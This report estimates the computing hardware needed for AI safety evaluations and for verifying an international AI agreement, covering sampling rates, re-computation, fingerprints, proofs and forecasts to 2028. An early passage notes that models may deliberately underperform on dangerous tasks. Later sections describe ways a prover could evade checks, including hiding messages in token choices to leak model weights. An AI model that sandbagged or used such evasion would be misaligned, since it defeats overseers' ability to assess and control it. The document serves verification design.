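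Reading activations takes little arithmetic, but storing them takes a lot of space. A model with 60 layers that represents each token with 7,000 numbers produces 840 kB of activations per token at 16 bits per number, counting only one list of numbers per layer. Storing the activations for 5 billion tokens would take 4.2 million GB, or 70,000 GB for a single layer. A probe that runs alongside the model only needs to save its outputs.

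Other tests change the model's weights. A model may refuse a dangerous task it could do, or deliberately do it badly, and evaluators can try to remove such behaviour by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further). Some companies offer fine-tuning through an API, but they choose what it can change. Fine-tuning a model independently requires access to its weights and much more memory than running it. In a common method, each parameter needs two bytes for the weight, two for the direction in which to adjust it and twelve for the training program's records. A trillion parameters then take 16 TB, which is more than the 13.4 TB in a GB200 rack and 32 times as much as running the same model at 4 bits. Evaluators can avoid most of this extra memory use by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small add-on.

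Developers are reluctant to hand over weights worth billions of dollars. The evaluator could instead work on the developer's own machines under supervision, or both sides could secure a facility together, as in some proposals for checking international agreements. Either way, the machine needs enough memory to hold the model at the precision being tested, plus whatever the evaluator adds.

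## How much hardware would verifying an international AI agreement need?

Suppose several governments agree that nobody may widely deploy a powerful AI model until it has passed certain safety tests. Each government will want evidence that the others are complying. Researchers call the party being checked the prover and the party checking it the verifier. A government could be both, since it would have to show its own compliance while checking everyone else's.

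The verifier would need AI chips that it trusts. Published proposals describe in some detail what those chips would do but say little about how many would be needed, so the estimates in this section are original calculations from the throughput figures given earlier. They range from a few seconds of one rack's time to 480 racks running continuously. Most of the difference depends on whether the verifier checks a fixed number of jobs or a fixed share of them.

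### Three jobs for the verifier's chips

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the verifier has to establish that the prover's declared work follows the rules and that the prover is not doing any large-scale undeclared work. Trusted AI chips help mainly with declared work, where they have three uses.

One use of the verifier's hardware would be to evaluate declared models. The work is the same as for any other evaluation, but there may be a lot of it. If provers declared 20 new models like Kimi K2.6 a month, and the verifier gave each one the twelve runs of 5 billion tokens described in the previous section, the work would occupy 1 to 46 GB200 racks all month. The low figure is for short inputs, and the high one is for long inputs that the rack processes from scratch.

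Another is re-computation, which means running a declared job again to see whether it gives the declared result. The job might be a single request, with its prompt, settings and answer, or a stretch of training between two saved copies of a model. Re-computation would expose a prover that declares an approved model but runs a different one.

A job can be exactly as declared and still break the rules, for example if the agreement bans a certain military use. The third task is therefore to have an inspecting model read the prover's records and report whether they contain anything forbidden. The verifier's staff never see the records.

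### Where the chips would be

Provers will not hand their models and customers' data to a rival, so where the chips are and who controls them matter as much as how many there are. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes one option, a neutral data centre run by a third country or an international institution. The prover and the verifier would both monitor it closely enough that nothing could enter or leave without the consent of both.

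The prover's own data centre would keep full records of its work and publish only their hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. To prove that a job was compliant, the prover would send its encrypted records to the neutral site. Chips there would confirm that the records match the published hashes, run the verifier's tests, report the result to both sides and delete the records. Harack and colleagues suggest having several such sites in different countries, so that no host could gain leverage by threatening to close the only one.

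Baker and colleagues describe a similar facility, which they call a trusted cluster. The verifier would supply, guard and operate the chips. People the prover trusts would control the surrounding room, block radio signals, supervise the operators and make sure nobody carries data out.

A 2026 working draft describes a verification system for rival states that puts the checking hardware inside the facility being checked. Devices on the network cables would hash all traffic entering and leaving groups of AI chips, and the verifier could later demand the data behind any hash. Each side would check that data on its own machines and compare results, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. The system is meant for existing data centres and for governments that want to start checking within weeks or months.

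None of these descriptions includes a full chip count. Harack and colleagues discuss "pods" of dozens to hundreds of chips, with Nvidia's 72-chip rack as an example, but don't say how many pods the neutral data centre would need. Baker and colleagues call for "small" clusters. The 2026 draft comes closest, suggesting that its checking environment might be as small as three server racks.

Under the draft, the whole system should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks by the end of 2025, so a 1% budget for monitoring them would equal the price of about 480 racks, which would also have to cover the network devices and physical security.

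### How many checks are enough

A verifier does not have to check everything. Suppose that a share f of the prover's jobs break the rules, and that the verifier picks jobs at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of being an innocent job. The chance that n independent picks are all innocent is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of finding at least one violation is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, the number of checks, n, has to be about 3 ÷ f, where f is the fraction of jobs that are violations. If one job in a thousand is a violation, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks. This number doesn't depend on the total number of jobs, so 3,000 checks are enough whether the prover has ten racks or ten thousand.

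The table gives the number of checks for several values of f. The last column shows how long a GB200 rack would take to recompute that many short requests to Kimi K2.6. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and the rack's speed of 3.8 million tokens per second is Epoch AI's estimate.

| Share of jobs that break the rules | Checks for 95% detection | Checks for 99% detection | Time on one rack for 95% |
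|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 | 0.7 seconds |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,600 | 7 seconds |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 46,000 | 71 seconds |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 460,000 | 12 minutes |

At the best speed that SemiAnalysis has measured, the 3,000 checks would take 30 seconds instead of 7.

A small share of a large fleet can still be a lot of computing. If 0.1% of the work on 48,000 racks broke the rules, the forbidden work would equal the full-time output of 48 racks, which may be more than the parties can tolerate. To detect violations equal to one rack's output, a verifier needs about 144,000 checks. The number of checks therefore grows with the fleet if the parties care about the absolute amount of forbidden work rather than its share, but one rack could still do 144,000 checks in less than six minutes.

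The verifier may also want a separate result for each site and period, because a violation at one site on one afternoon could go unnoticed in a worldwide average. Taking 3,000 samples every hour from each of 1,000 data centres would mean 72 million checks a day, which two racks could just about handle.

### Why re-computation is faster than writing

A model has to write its answer one token at a time, a process called decode, but the verifier already has the finished text. The verifier can feed the prompt and the answer to the model together in a single pass, called prefill, and see which token the model would have chosen at every position. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking the output of AI services, puts the throughput of prefill at three to five times that of decode.

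The saving is smaller when the original machine was already working efficiently. At Epoch AI's estimated speed, a fully loaded rack spends about 2.4 milliseconds on each short request, mostly on the prompt. Re-computing the request as a single prefill would take about 1.9 milliseconds, roughly a fifth less. The times in the tables don't include this saving. The verifier saves much more on requests with short prompts and long answers, or when the service keeps its batches small to answer quickly.

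### From one rack to 480

The next table compares the sampling cases with more demanding kinds of checking. All cases except the training run are based on a model like Kimi K2.6.

| What the verifier does | Racks needed |
|---|---|
| Re-computes 3,000 short requests | 1, for 7 seconds |
| Re-computes 3,000 requests with 128,000 input tokens | 1, for 5 minutes |
| Re-computes 3,000 short requests an hour from each of 1,000 sites | 2, continuously |
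| Re-runs a quarter of a two-month training run on 4,000 chips | 14, for two months |
| Reads 1% of the text that 48,000 racks process, using a smaller model | about 80, continuously |
| Re-runs 1% of the work of 48,000 racks | up to 480, continuously |

The 480 racks in the last row are 1% of 48,000, which assumes that repeating a job takes as much computing as doing it the first time. If all the work were short requests, the saving from prefill would reduce the figure to about 380. If prefill made every check three to five times as fast, 96 to 160 racks would be enough. The full 480 racks would contain about 35,000 chips and draw around 72 megawatts at peak.

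If 48,000 fully loaded racks answered only short requests, they would handle about 1.7 trillion a day. Re-running 1% of those requests would mean 17 billion checks, nearly 6 million times the 3,000 needed to detect a violation rate of 0.1%. The extra checks would help only with very rare violations, and even then any particular forbidden request would have a 99% chance of not being checked. A fixed 1% rule may be easy to negotiate, but it is a poor way to decide how much hardware to buy.

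Training is harder to sample because it comes in larger pieces. Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. If a developer saved 1,000 checkpoints during a two-month run on 4,000 chips, the size of Mistral's run for Large 4, one 72-chip rack would need more than three days to repeat the work between two neighbouring checkpoints. To have a 95% chance of catching a developer that had falsified ten of the 1,000 intervals, a verifier would have to repeat about 260 of them, or about a quarter of the run.

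These checks would take far less computation if developers kept more frequent records. If the developer recorded each of a million small steps in the same run, the verifier could re-run 300 of them in about a day on one rack and have the same chance of finding a 1% violation. A model with a trillion parameters might need two racks, because training it takes more memory than one GB200 rack has. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes dividing both training and inference into blocks that a customer can check separately. Each check needs only the data at the block's edges, so any number of machines can work on the checks at once.

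Searching records takes a lot of hardware for another reason. Forbidden requests may be extremely rare, so a sample will probably miss them. An inspecting model the size of gpt-oss-120b does about a sixth as much arithmetic per token as K2.6, so it could read 1% of the fleet's text on about 80 racks. Reading everything would take roughly 7,700 racks, or 16% of the fleet, well above even the looser cost target. A verifier would have to use a much smaller model for the first pass or skip the text that agents resend at every step.

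### What the sampling rule assumes

The rule works only if the prover cannot predict or influence which jobs the verifier will choose. The prover therefore has to publish hashes of all its records before the verifier picks. Baker and colleagues considered letting the prover choose the sample by a fixed rule, such as keeping every record whose hash falls in a certain range. But a dishonest prover might make tiny changes to a record until its hash fell outside that range.

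The rule also assumes that a check always recognises a violation. If each check has only a one in ten chance of doing so, the verifier needs 30,000 checks instead of 3,000. A test that wrongly flags 1% of honest jobs would produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 checks, and the parties need a way to settle these before anyone makes an accusation. Testing more text from the same machine could settle some of them, and it takes little computing.

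Above all, the rule assumes that the prover has declared the forbidden work, because a sample of declared jobs, however large, cannot reveal an undeclared one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this with a gateway device that hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out of a data centre. The prover must later show that its declared jobs account for that traffic.

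Baker and colleagues also propose comparing the chips' measured electricity use with what the declared jobs should have used. A prover could try to defeat this by padding its declarations, for example by claiming to have run the same job more often than it did and using that time for something else. The verifier would have to look for duplicates and for code that does no useful work.

These measures need many devices but few AI chips. Baker and colleagues think that precise monitoring might take one sensor or network device for every AI chip, or about 3.5 million devices for 48,000 racks. If the parties accept larger errors, they could use one device per rack, or 48,000 in total. None of these devices would detect a hidden data centre. To rule one out, the verifier would have to track chips from the factory onwards or rely on inspections, whistleblowers and spies.

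### Why honest results differ

Even an honest prover may get different results when it repeats the same computation. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums into parts, and how they split them can depend on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch.

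*MarginGate* (2026) found that changing the batch size changed between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens in two small Llama models. At those rates, a 1,000-token answer would be identical less than 5% of the time. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer may differ too, because the model is continuing a different text. A verifier that asked the model the same question again would therefore often get a different answer, even from an honest prover.

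One remedy is to make the computation exactly repeatable. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to this and a way around each. The prover can record the random numbers it used to pick tokens, keep batches whole so that the verifier can re-run them unchanged, and calculate with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. They expect the cost to be low for inference, and estimate that storing the text as a record costs around 0.01% as much as processing it.

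The other remedy is to accept small differences and look for large ones. Karvonen and colleagues have the verifier use the same random numbers as the prover and process the finished text in one pass. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where a token differs, the verifier calculates how far the prover's token scored below its own. Rounding errors change the choice only when the top tokens have nearly equal scores, while a different model often chooses tokens that score much lower under the declared model.

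A single token is weak evidence, so the method averages the scores over many tokens. With 300 tokens of output, it could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had secretly reduced a model to 4-bit precision. Detecting subtler changes took up to a few thousand tokens. This affects the sampling rule, because a single short answer may be too short for a reliable check.

### Matching the prover's chips

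Tolerance-based checks work best when both sides use the same hardware. When Karvonen and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, honest runs on two types of Nvidia chip differed enough to partly hide a small change in how the model picked its tokens. The change was much easier to detect when both sides used the same type of chip.

The verifier could buy the same chips as the prover, but if the prover's country designed or made those chips, they might contain hidden circuits that recognise a check and give false results. The 2026 working draft offers a partial defence in which the machine that repeats a job never receives the prover's claimed answer, so it cannot copy that answer. A separate, much simpler device compares the two answers.

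Baker and colleagues suggest several other safeguards. The prover could convert its code to run on chips the verifier trusts, which would limit how much any hidden behaviour could change the results. The verifier could also compare the suspect chips' power use with the predictions of a model of their design.

As a last resort, the verifier could emulate the prover's chips, which means imitating them in software on trusted hardware. An AI chip does a huge number of multiplications at once in circuits built for that purpose. An emulator loses the benefit of those circuits because it needs many ordinary instructions to reproduce each operation, including its exact rounding. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that emulation would take around 10,000 times as much computation. This is only one person's estimate, but even a tenth of that overhead would rule out large-scale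 use. At 10,000 times the computation, checking 3,000 short requests would take the equivalent of one rack for 19 hours instead of 7 seconds. Re-running 1% of the fleet's work would take the equivalent of 4.8 million racks, a hundred times as many as the fleet contains.

Copying a single pod of each kind of machine that the provers use, as Baker and colleagues also propose, is much cheaper. A verifier facing ten kinds of machine would need about ten pods, even if two could handle all the samples. The size of the verifier's cluster may therefore depend more on the variety of the provers' hardware than on the number of checks.

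### What verification costs the prover

The prover may also lose some computing power to the measures that make its work checkable. The table lists the main figures, which are not directly comparable because they come from different models and kinds of work.

| Method | Extra cost to the prover | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing tokens with shared random numbers | None | Tests on models with up to 30 billion parameters |
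| Fingerprints of activations | 0.26 ms and 8 bytes per token | Measured on Llama 2-13B |
| Exactly repeatable training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter Llama with eight H100s |
| Zero-knowledge proof of one pass through a model | Roughly 13 to 30 minutes | Measured on Llama 2-13B |
| Zero-knowledge checks during training | 2–10%, plus the cost of the proofs | Estimate for a 405-billion-parameter model |

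The fingerprints come from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). As the model writes, the prover's software takes the 128 largest numbers in the final layer's activations once every 32 tokens and packs them into 258 bytes. It uses the largest because rounding errors affect them least. The verifier recomputes the same numbers and checks that they are close enough. Fingerprinting adds 0.26 milliseconds to the roughly 8 milliseconds an H100 needs to read the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model, which would slow a single user's answer by about 3%. Each check took the verifier 81 milliseconds, so 3,000 would take about four minutes.

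In tests on small models, the method detected every change of model or prompt, with no false alarms. But Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a prover could still cheat by writing the answer with a small model, then running the large model once over the finished text to produce genuine fingerprints. Shared random numbers make this much harder, because the tokens must then be the ones the large model would have picked.

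Confidential computing is a feature of some chips that encrypts the data they are processing and lets them sign a statement of which software they are running. Harack and colleagues would use it in the neutral data centre so that both sides could load secret data onto the same machine. There are few measurements of how much it slows down large models. The clearer problem is that it does not yet work across several AI chips at once, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That paper relies on an earlier source, which also mentions Nvidia's plans to add multi-chip support, so the limit may not apply to the newest racks. Where it does apply, the whole model would have to fit on one chip, and an H100 can hold at most 160 billion parameters at 4 bits, far too few for a leading model.

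Companies have also been slow to offer the feature to customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents a confidential version of its service. According to the paper, the technology is mature enough that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it.

A zero-knowledge proof would, in principle, remove the need for a shared facility. It shows mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about the data or the model. But it is slow. For a single pass through Llama 2-13B, zkLLM, the best-known system for language models, takes 986 seconds for one stage and 803 for another. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time needed to check the proof, while Karvonen and colleagues describe it as part of producing one. Either way, 803 seconds is about 10,000 times as long as the 81 milliseconds that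 a fingerprint check takes on the same model.

Proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take weeks. If one proof could instead cover a finished answer in a single pass, as re-computation does, 28 to 62 chips could produce 3,000 proofs in a day. Proofs may therefore be practical for a small sample of work on a small model long before they are practical for everything. Nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a trillion parameters.

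Training has looked even less promising, with one earlier estimate putting the overhead at about 500,000 times the computation used for training. In June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposed a way to avoid most of that overhead. The developer would publish hashes of selected intermediate results at every training step, while devices on the network hash the data passing between servers. The verifier would then pick a few steps at random. The developer would repeat those steps on its ordinary chips and prove only that a random sample of the numbers is correct and matches the hashes.

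Making the training exactly repeatable and calculating the hashes would add an estimated $2 million to $10 million to a training run costing $100 million, with most of that going to repeatability. The developer would also need 81 TB of storage to keep the weights from the last 100 steps of a 405-billion-parameter model, which costs very little by comparison. The estimate doesn't include the proofs.

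The plan also covers only the first stage of training, and only for dense models. The largest open models are all mixture-of-experts models, and developers now do much of their later training by reinforcement learning, so the plan does not yet cover the models an agreement would most likely be about. One common way of dividing a model among chips also requires data exchanges that are hard to make repeatable, and doing so with current software cuts the speed of those exchanges by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose new software to solve this and expect a working demonstration to take about three years.

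## Why are projections of verification hardware so uncertain?

One formula gives the number of racks a verifier needs:

racks = output tokens checked per day × overhead × redundancy ÷ output tokens one rack produces per day

Overhead is the computing that a check takes compared with doing the job once. It can be below 1, because a machine can process a finished answer faster than it can write one, and it rises above 1 if the verifier has to repeat failed tests. Redundancy is the number of separate times the parties run the whole set of checks, for example once on each side's machines. There is also a minimum, because each set of machines has to hold the largest model:

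minimum racks = redundancy × (memory for the largest model ÷ memory per rack, rounded up)

The formula multiplies its inputs, so their errors multiply too. If each of the four inputs were three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81. Most of the inputs have a recent trend that a planner could extend to 2028, but any of these trends could break.

### Model size

The largest well-known open models grew about sevenfold in the two years to July 2026, when Kimi K3 reached 2.8 trillion parameters. At that pace, the largest would have about 30 trillion by the end of 2028. With 4.5 bits per parameter, as in K3's file, the weights would take 17 TB. They would fit in a Vera Rubin rack but not in a GB200 rack.

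Speed depends more on active parameters. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects in its central scenario that the compute of the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year until 2030. Under the Chinchilla rule, the active parameter count grows with the square root of training compute, or about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise from K3's 104 billion to about 650 billion by the end of 2028.

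Growth could be much slower. Developers now train on far more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, and leading models probably shrank for a time after GPT-4. Disappointing progress could also stop investment from growing. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, where this happens, the largest training cluster costs $30 billion in 2030 instead of $200 billion.

### Tokens per task

The best models can manage tasks about ten times longer each year, and tests of those abilities are getting longer too. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic on commercial services. There is also evidence that each completed task takes more tokens than before. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compared token prices with the price of completed tasks, and found that the price per task had stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens.

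The time each attempt takes may slow this trend before cost does. The evaluation described earlier allowed a million output tokens per attempt. If that limit grew tenfold a year, it would reach 100 million in two years, and an attempt that long would take 19 days at 60 tokens per second. METR's tests before a model's release have lasted ten business days. Evaluators would have to cap the length of attempts or let many agents share one task. An attempt of 20 million tokens takes about four days, which is closer to what a release schedule allows.

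### The falling price of a fixed result

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

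Other measurements give different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Zhu's index, which adjusts prices across the whole market for model quality, falls by only about half each year. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes that rate enough to make the annual fall as small as 1.3-fold or as large as 3.4-fold, depending on the direction of the change. Zhu's rate is probably lower than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a score, while many customers pay for other models.

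A verifier can use only part of these savings because it has to run the model that the prover declared. Better chips and software make that model cheaper to run, but a smaller model with the same ability can't replace it. For example, if the prover used the January 2025 model, the verifier could not reproduce its answers with GPT-5.6 Luna, no matter how similar their scores are.

The newest model also has no cheaper equivalent yet. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, points out that reasoning models do better the more computing they use, so testing what the best ones can do gets more expensive while last year's abilities get cheaper. Cottier estimates that thorough and timely evaluation costs perhaps millions of dollars a year.

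As AI gets cheaper, the amount of checking needed can also increase. Roodman and Bye say AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as computing. If they compare the rates on a logarithmic scale, computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which leaves a factor of about 8.5 for smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. Suppose the computing needed for a forbidden task falls by a factor of 8.5 each year, while the provers' fleet grows 3.4-fold. The task's share of all work then falls by a factor of 29 a year, or more than 800 in two years. Over those two years, the number of random checks needed to catch it would rise from 3,000 to about 2.5 million.

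A few racks could still do 2.5 million checks in a day. The harder problem is that the work may leave the large data centres. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download such a model, so a verifier at the large data centres would observe only some of its use.

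Cheap models also let many more agents run at once. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion that could soon run simultaneously on such models. An agreement limited to the most capable models would leave out most of those agents, while one covering any model above a fixed level of ability would include more of them every year.

### Faster chips

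A verifier needs fewer racks if each rack is faster. In the MLPerf tests without a time limit, a Vera Rubin rack produces 2.3 times as many tokens as a GB200 rack, and new software raised the output of GB200 chips by 80% in a year. Together, these gains would make a rack about four times as productive.

Forecasts based on arithmetic speed alone can miss much of the improvement. Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold while its arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure, introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), also counts memory and the links between chips. Agent work benefits from both because it spends so much time reading long caches. Forecasts based on arithmetic speed could just as easily overstate the improvement, as they would for the GB300 rack, which has more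 arithmetic speed than the GB200 rack but no more memory bandwidth.

### Models, versions and jobs covered

Epoch AI's 2025 forecast also gives a rough idea of how many models an agreement might cover. It counts "notable" models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The first such model was Grok-3, in February 2025.

| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 | New models per month in 2028 |
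|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 | 1 |
| Median | 30 | 235 | 5 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 | 11 |

The last column is an original calculation that assumes steady percentage growth between the two dates. The true numbers could be higher, because Epoch AI counts only publicly known models that meet its standard of notability and treats all versions made from one training run as a single model. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as one, although a safety evaluator would want to test both.

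The number of models an agreement covers depends as much on how it defines its threshold as on the forecast. A fixed threshold covers more models each year as computing gets cheaper. If the agreement instead covered only models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one, Epoch AI's scenarios would give 3, 11 or 56 models in all of 2030.

There is no trend to extend for the share of work that a verifier checks, since no such agreement exists. If the parties choose a fixed share, the formula becomes simpler:

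racks = share checked × provers' racks × overhead × redundancy × (speed of provers' racks ÷ speed of verifier's racks)

Model size and tokens per task cancel out, because they slow both sides' machines equally. The size of the fleet then matters a great deal, though it hardly matters when the verifier takes a fixed number of samples. Bogaart and colleagues report that new computing capacity doubles every nine months.

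### Chips that both sides trust

The formula also assumes that the verifier can use modern chips, which may not be true. Harack and colleagues conclude that advanced chips are very hard to verify unless the parties build them together, because their design and manufacture involve closely guarded secrets. They also warn that hardware built so that others can verify it may be much slower.

An attacker can secretly alter a chip in many ways. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* lists malicious circuit designs bought from a third party, changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, and the substitution of a different chip inside the package. A software update cannot fix any of these after installation. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) reviews the available defences and finds that none is sufficient on its own.

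Suppose the parties trusted only H100s, perhaps because they had kept a stock of them under joint guard. An H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits it performs about 2 quadrillion operations per second, so matching the 4-bit speed of one GB200 rack would take about 360 H100s, or about 730 if the software had to calculate at 16 bits. The verifier would therefore need five to ten times as many chips for the same work.

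Matching the rack's memory or bandwidth would take only about 170 H100s, so the penalty is smaller for work limited by either one. But H100 servers closely link only eight chips, so very large models run slowly on them. The gap would also widen each year if provers kept buying faster machines while the verifier kept its old ones.

A verifier might avoid this penalty by using chips it doesn't trust. *Fingerprinting* suggests repeating a job on hardware identical to the prover's while network taps control what information the machine can receive and send. If that works, the verifier could use the latest chips without either side having to trust them. However, it would need several kinds of chip. Huawei's data centre in Horinger uses the company's own Ascend chips and has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our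 latest work*. An agreement between China and the United States would have to cover both data centres.

Others are less optimistic that the parties can agree on a shared machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". It adds that many other verification methods will be hard to protect against cheating, especially as algorithms improve and developers learn to spread training over many sites.

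### How earlier forecasts fared

In May 2025, Cottier said that the price of a given benchmark result was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and warned that the trend might not continue. Roodman and Bye later found an average of 13-fold, near the bottom of that range. Their rate slows from 75-fold for recently reached scores to 4.7-fold after two years, which is below Cottier's range.

This is an imperfect test, because the two estimates cover overlapping periods and Roodman and Bye measured the cost of a whole answer, including any increase in tokens. Cottier was right about the direction, but the range was too wide to plan with. Over two years, a 9-fold annual fall cuts the cost of a result by a factor of 81, and a 900-fold annual fall cuts it by a factor of 810,000.

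A more recent forecast, published by Epoch AI in May 2026, came closer. It projected that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size would grow 3.4-fold a year. Jason Li's figure for agent work is about a third higher, and the figure for arithmetic speed is about a quarter lower. Epoch AI had also noted in the May article that growth could be closer to 4.1-fold while memory bandwidth was the main limit.

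Forecasts of model size have a worse record. Anyone who extended the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have expected models with close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024, but the largest well-known open model at that time had 671 billion. A planner who bought enough hardware to run models of the expected size would have bought far too much.

### Three cases for 2028

The next table puts values for the end of 2028 into the formula. The cases are original calculations, not published forecasts. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that a GB200 rack produces 125,000 output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6 when each request has 25,000 input tokens. The speed for other models and racks is then:

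output tokens per second = 125,000 × rack speed relative to a GB200 rack × 32 billion ÷ active parameters

This somewhat overstates the effect of model size, because attention usually grows more slowly than the number of active parameters. A "test run" is one pass through the evaluation described earlier, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each. The middle case allows 4 million output tokens per attempt, and the high case 20 million.

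| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models covered per month | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| Test runs per model | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Output tokens per test run | 5 billion | 20 billion | 100 billion |
| Requests sampled per day, with 1,000 output tokens each | 3,000 | 3 million | 72 million |
| **Output tokens checked per day** | 0.5 billion | 43 billion | 950 billion |
| Overhead | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
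| Redundancy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total parameters, stored at about 4.5 bits | 3 trillion | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Active parameters | 100 billion | 320 billion | 650 billion |
| Rack speed relative to a GB200 rack | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| **Output tokens per second per rack** | 160,000 | 25,000 | 6,200 |
| Racks from the formula | 0.04 | 60 | 11,000 |
| Minimum racks to hold the model | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| **Racks needed** | 1 | 60 | 11,000 |

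The low case assumes that models stay about the size of Kimi K3, tests don't get longer, and the verifier can use the newest racks and software. One rack would then be idle most of the time. In the middle case, the verifier samples 3,000 requests a day from each of 1,000 data centres, and in the high case it samples 3,000 an hour from each.

The high case is unlikely, because every input has to be unfavourable at once. The verifier would need 11,000 GB200 racks, nearly a quarter as many racks as Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. But if the arithmetic speed of the provers' fleet rose 2.6-fold to 3.4-fold a year from then on, the fleet would equal 840,000 to 1.9 million GB200 racks by the end of 2028. The verifier's racks would be about 1% of that, close to the stricter cost target in the 2026 draft on verification between rival states.

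To see which inputs matter most, the next table starts from the middle case of 60 racks and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Racks with the low-case value | Racks with the high-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens per test run | 18 | 282 |
| New models covered per month | 15 | 126 |
| Active parameters | 19 | 121 |
| Test runs per model | 18 | 115 |
| Rack speed | 30 | 119 |
| Requests sampled per day | 56 | 156 |
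| Redundancy | 30 | 90 |
| Overhead | 40 | 80 |

Test length has the largest effect: going from its low value to its high value changes the projected amount of hardware by a factor of 16. Model size gets far more attention but changes the projection by a factor of six. Evaluations account for more than nine tenths of the work in the middle case, so even cutting the number of sampled requests a thousandfold saves only four racks.

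Some political and technical choices have much larger effects than any of these trends. The following changes also start from the middle case.

| Choice | Racks needed |
|---|---|
| The parties trust only H100s | 600 to 1,200 sets of 72 chips |
| The verifier re-runs 1% of all declared work | 13,000 to 28,000 |
| The verifier emulates the prover's chips for every sampled request | about 28,000 |

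The chips in the first row would cost $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion at $30,000 per H100, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation. The second row uses the range of fleet sizes given above. The third row applies the 10,000-fold overhead that one of Baker and colleagues' interviewees estimated for emulation, and assumes that the evaluations run on ordinary chips.

Choosing between a fixed number of samples and a fixed share of the work therefore changes the projection by a factor of 200 to 500. Better forecasts of chips or models would not help with that choice.

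### Questions that more data will not settle

The largest unknown is what the agreement would require. Baker and colleagues distinguish whether a party followed a technical rule from whether the rule makes anyone safer. A verifier might prove that a model scored below a limit on some test, but the test might miss the danger. If the parties then added tests or lowered the limit, the amount of hardware needed would change even if every technical forecast had been right.

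They would also have to decide how exact a match to require. Checks that tolerate small differences let a prover hide messages by choosing between tokens that both look acceptable. *Fingerprinting* estimates that a prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each writing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. The figure is a worst case in which the attacker controls all the output.

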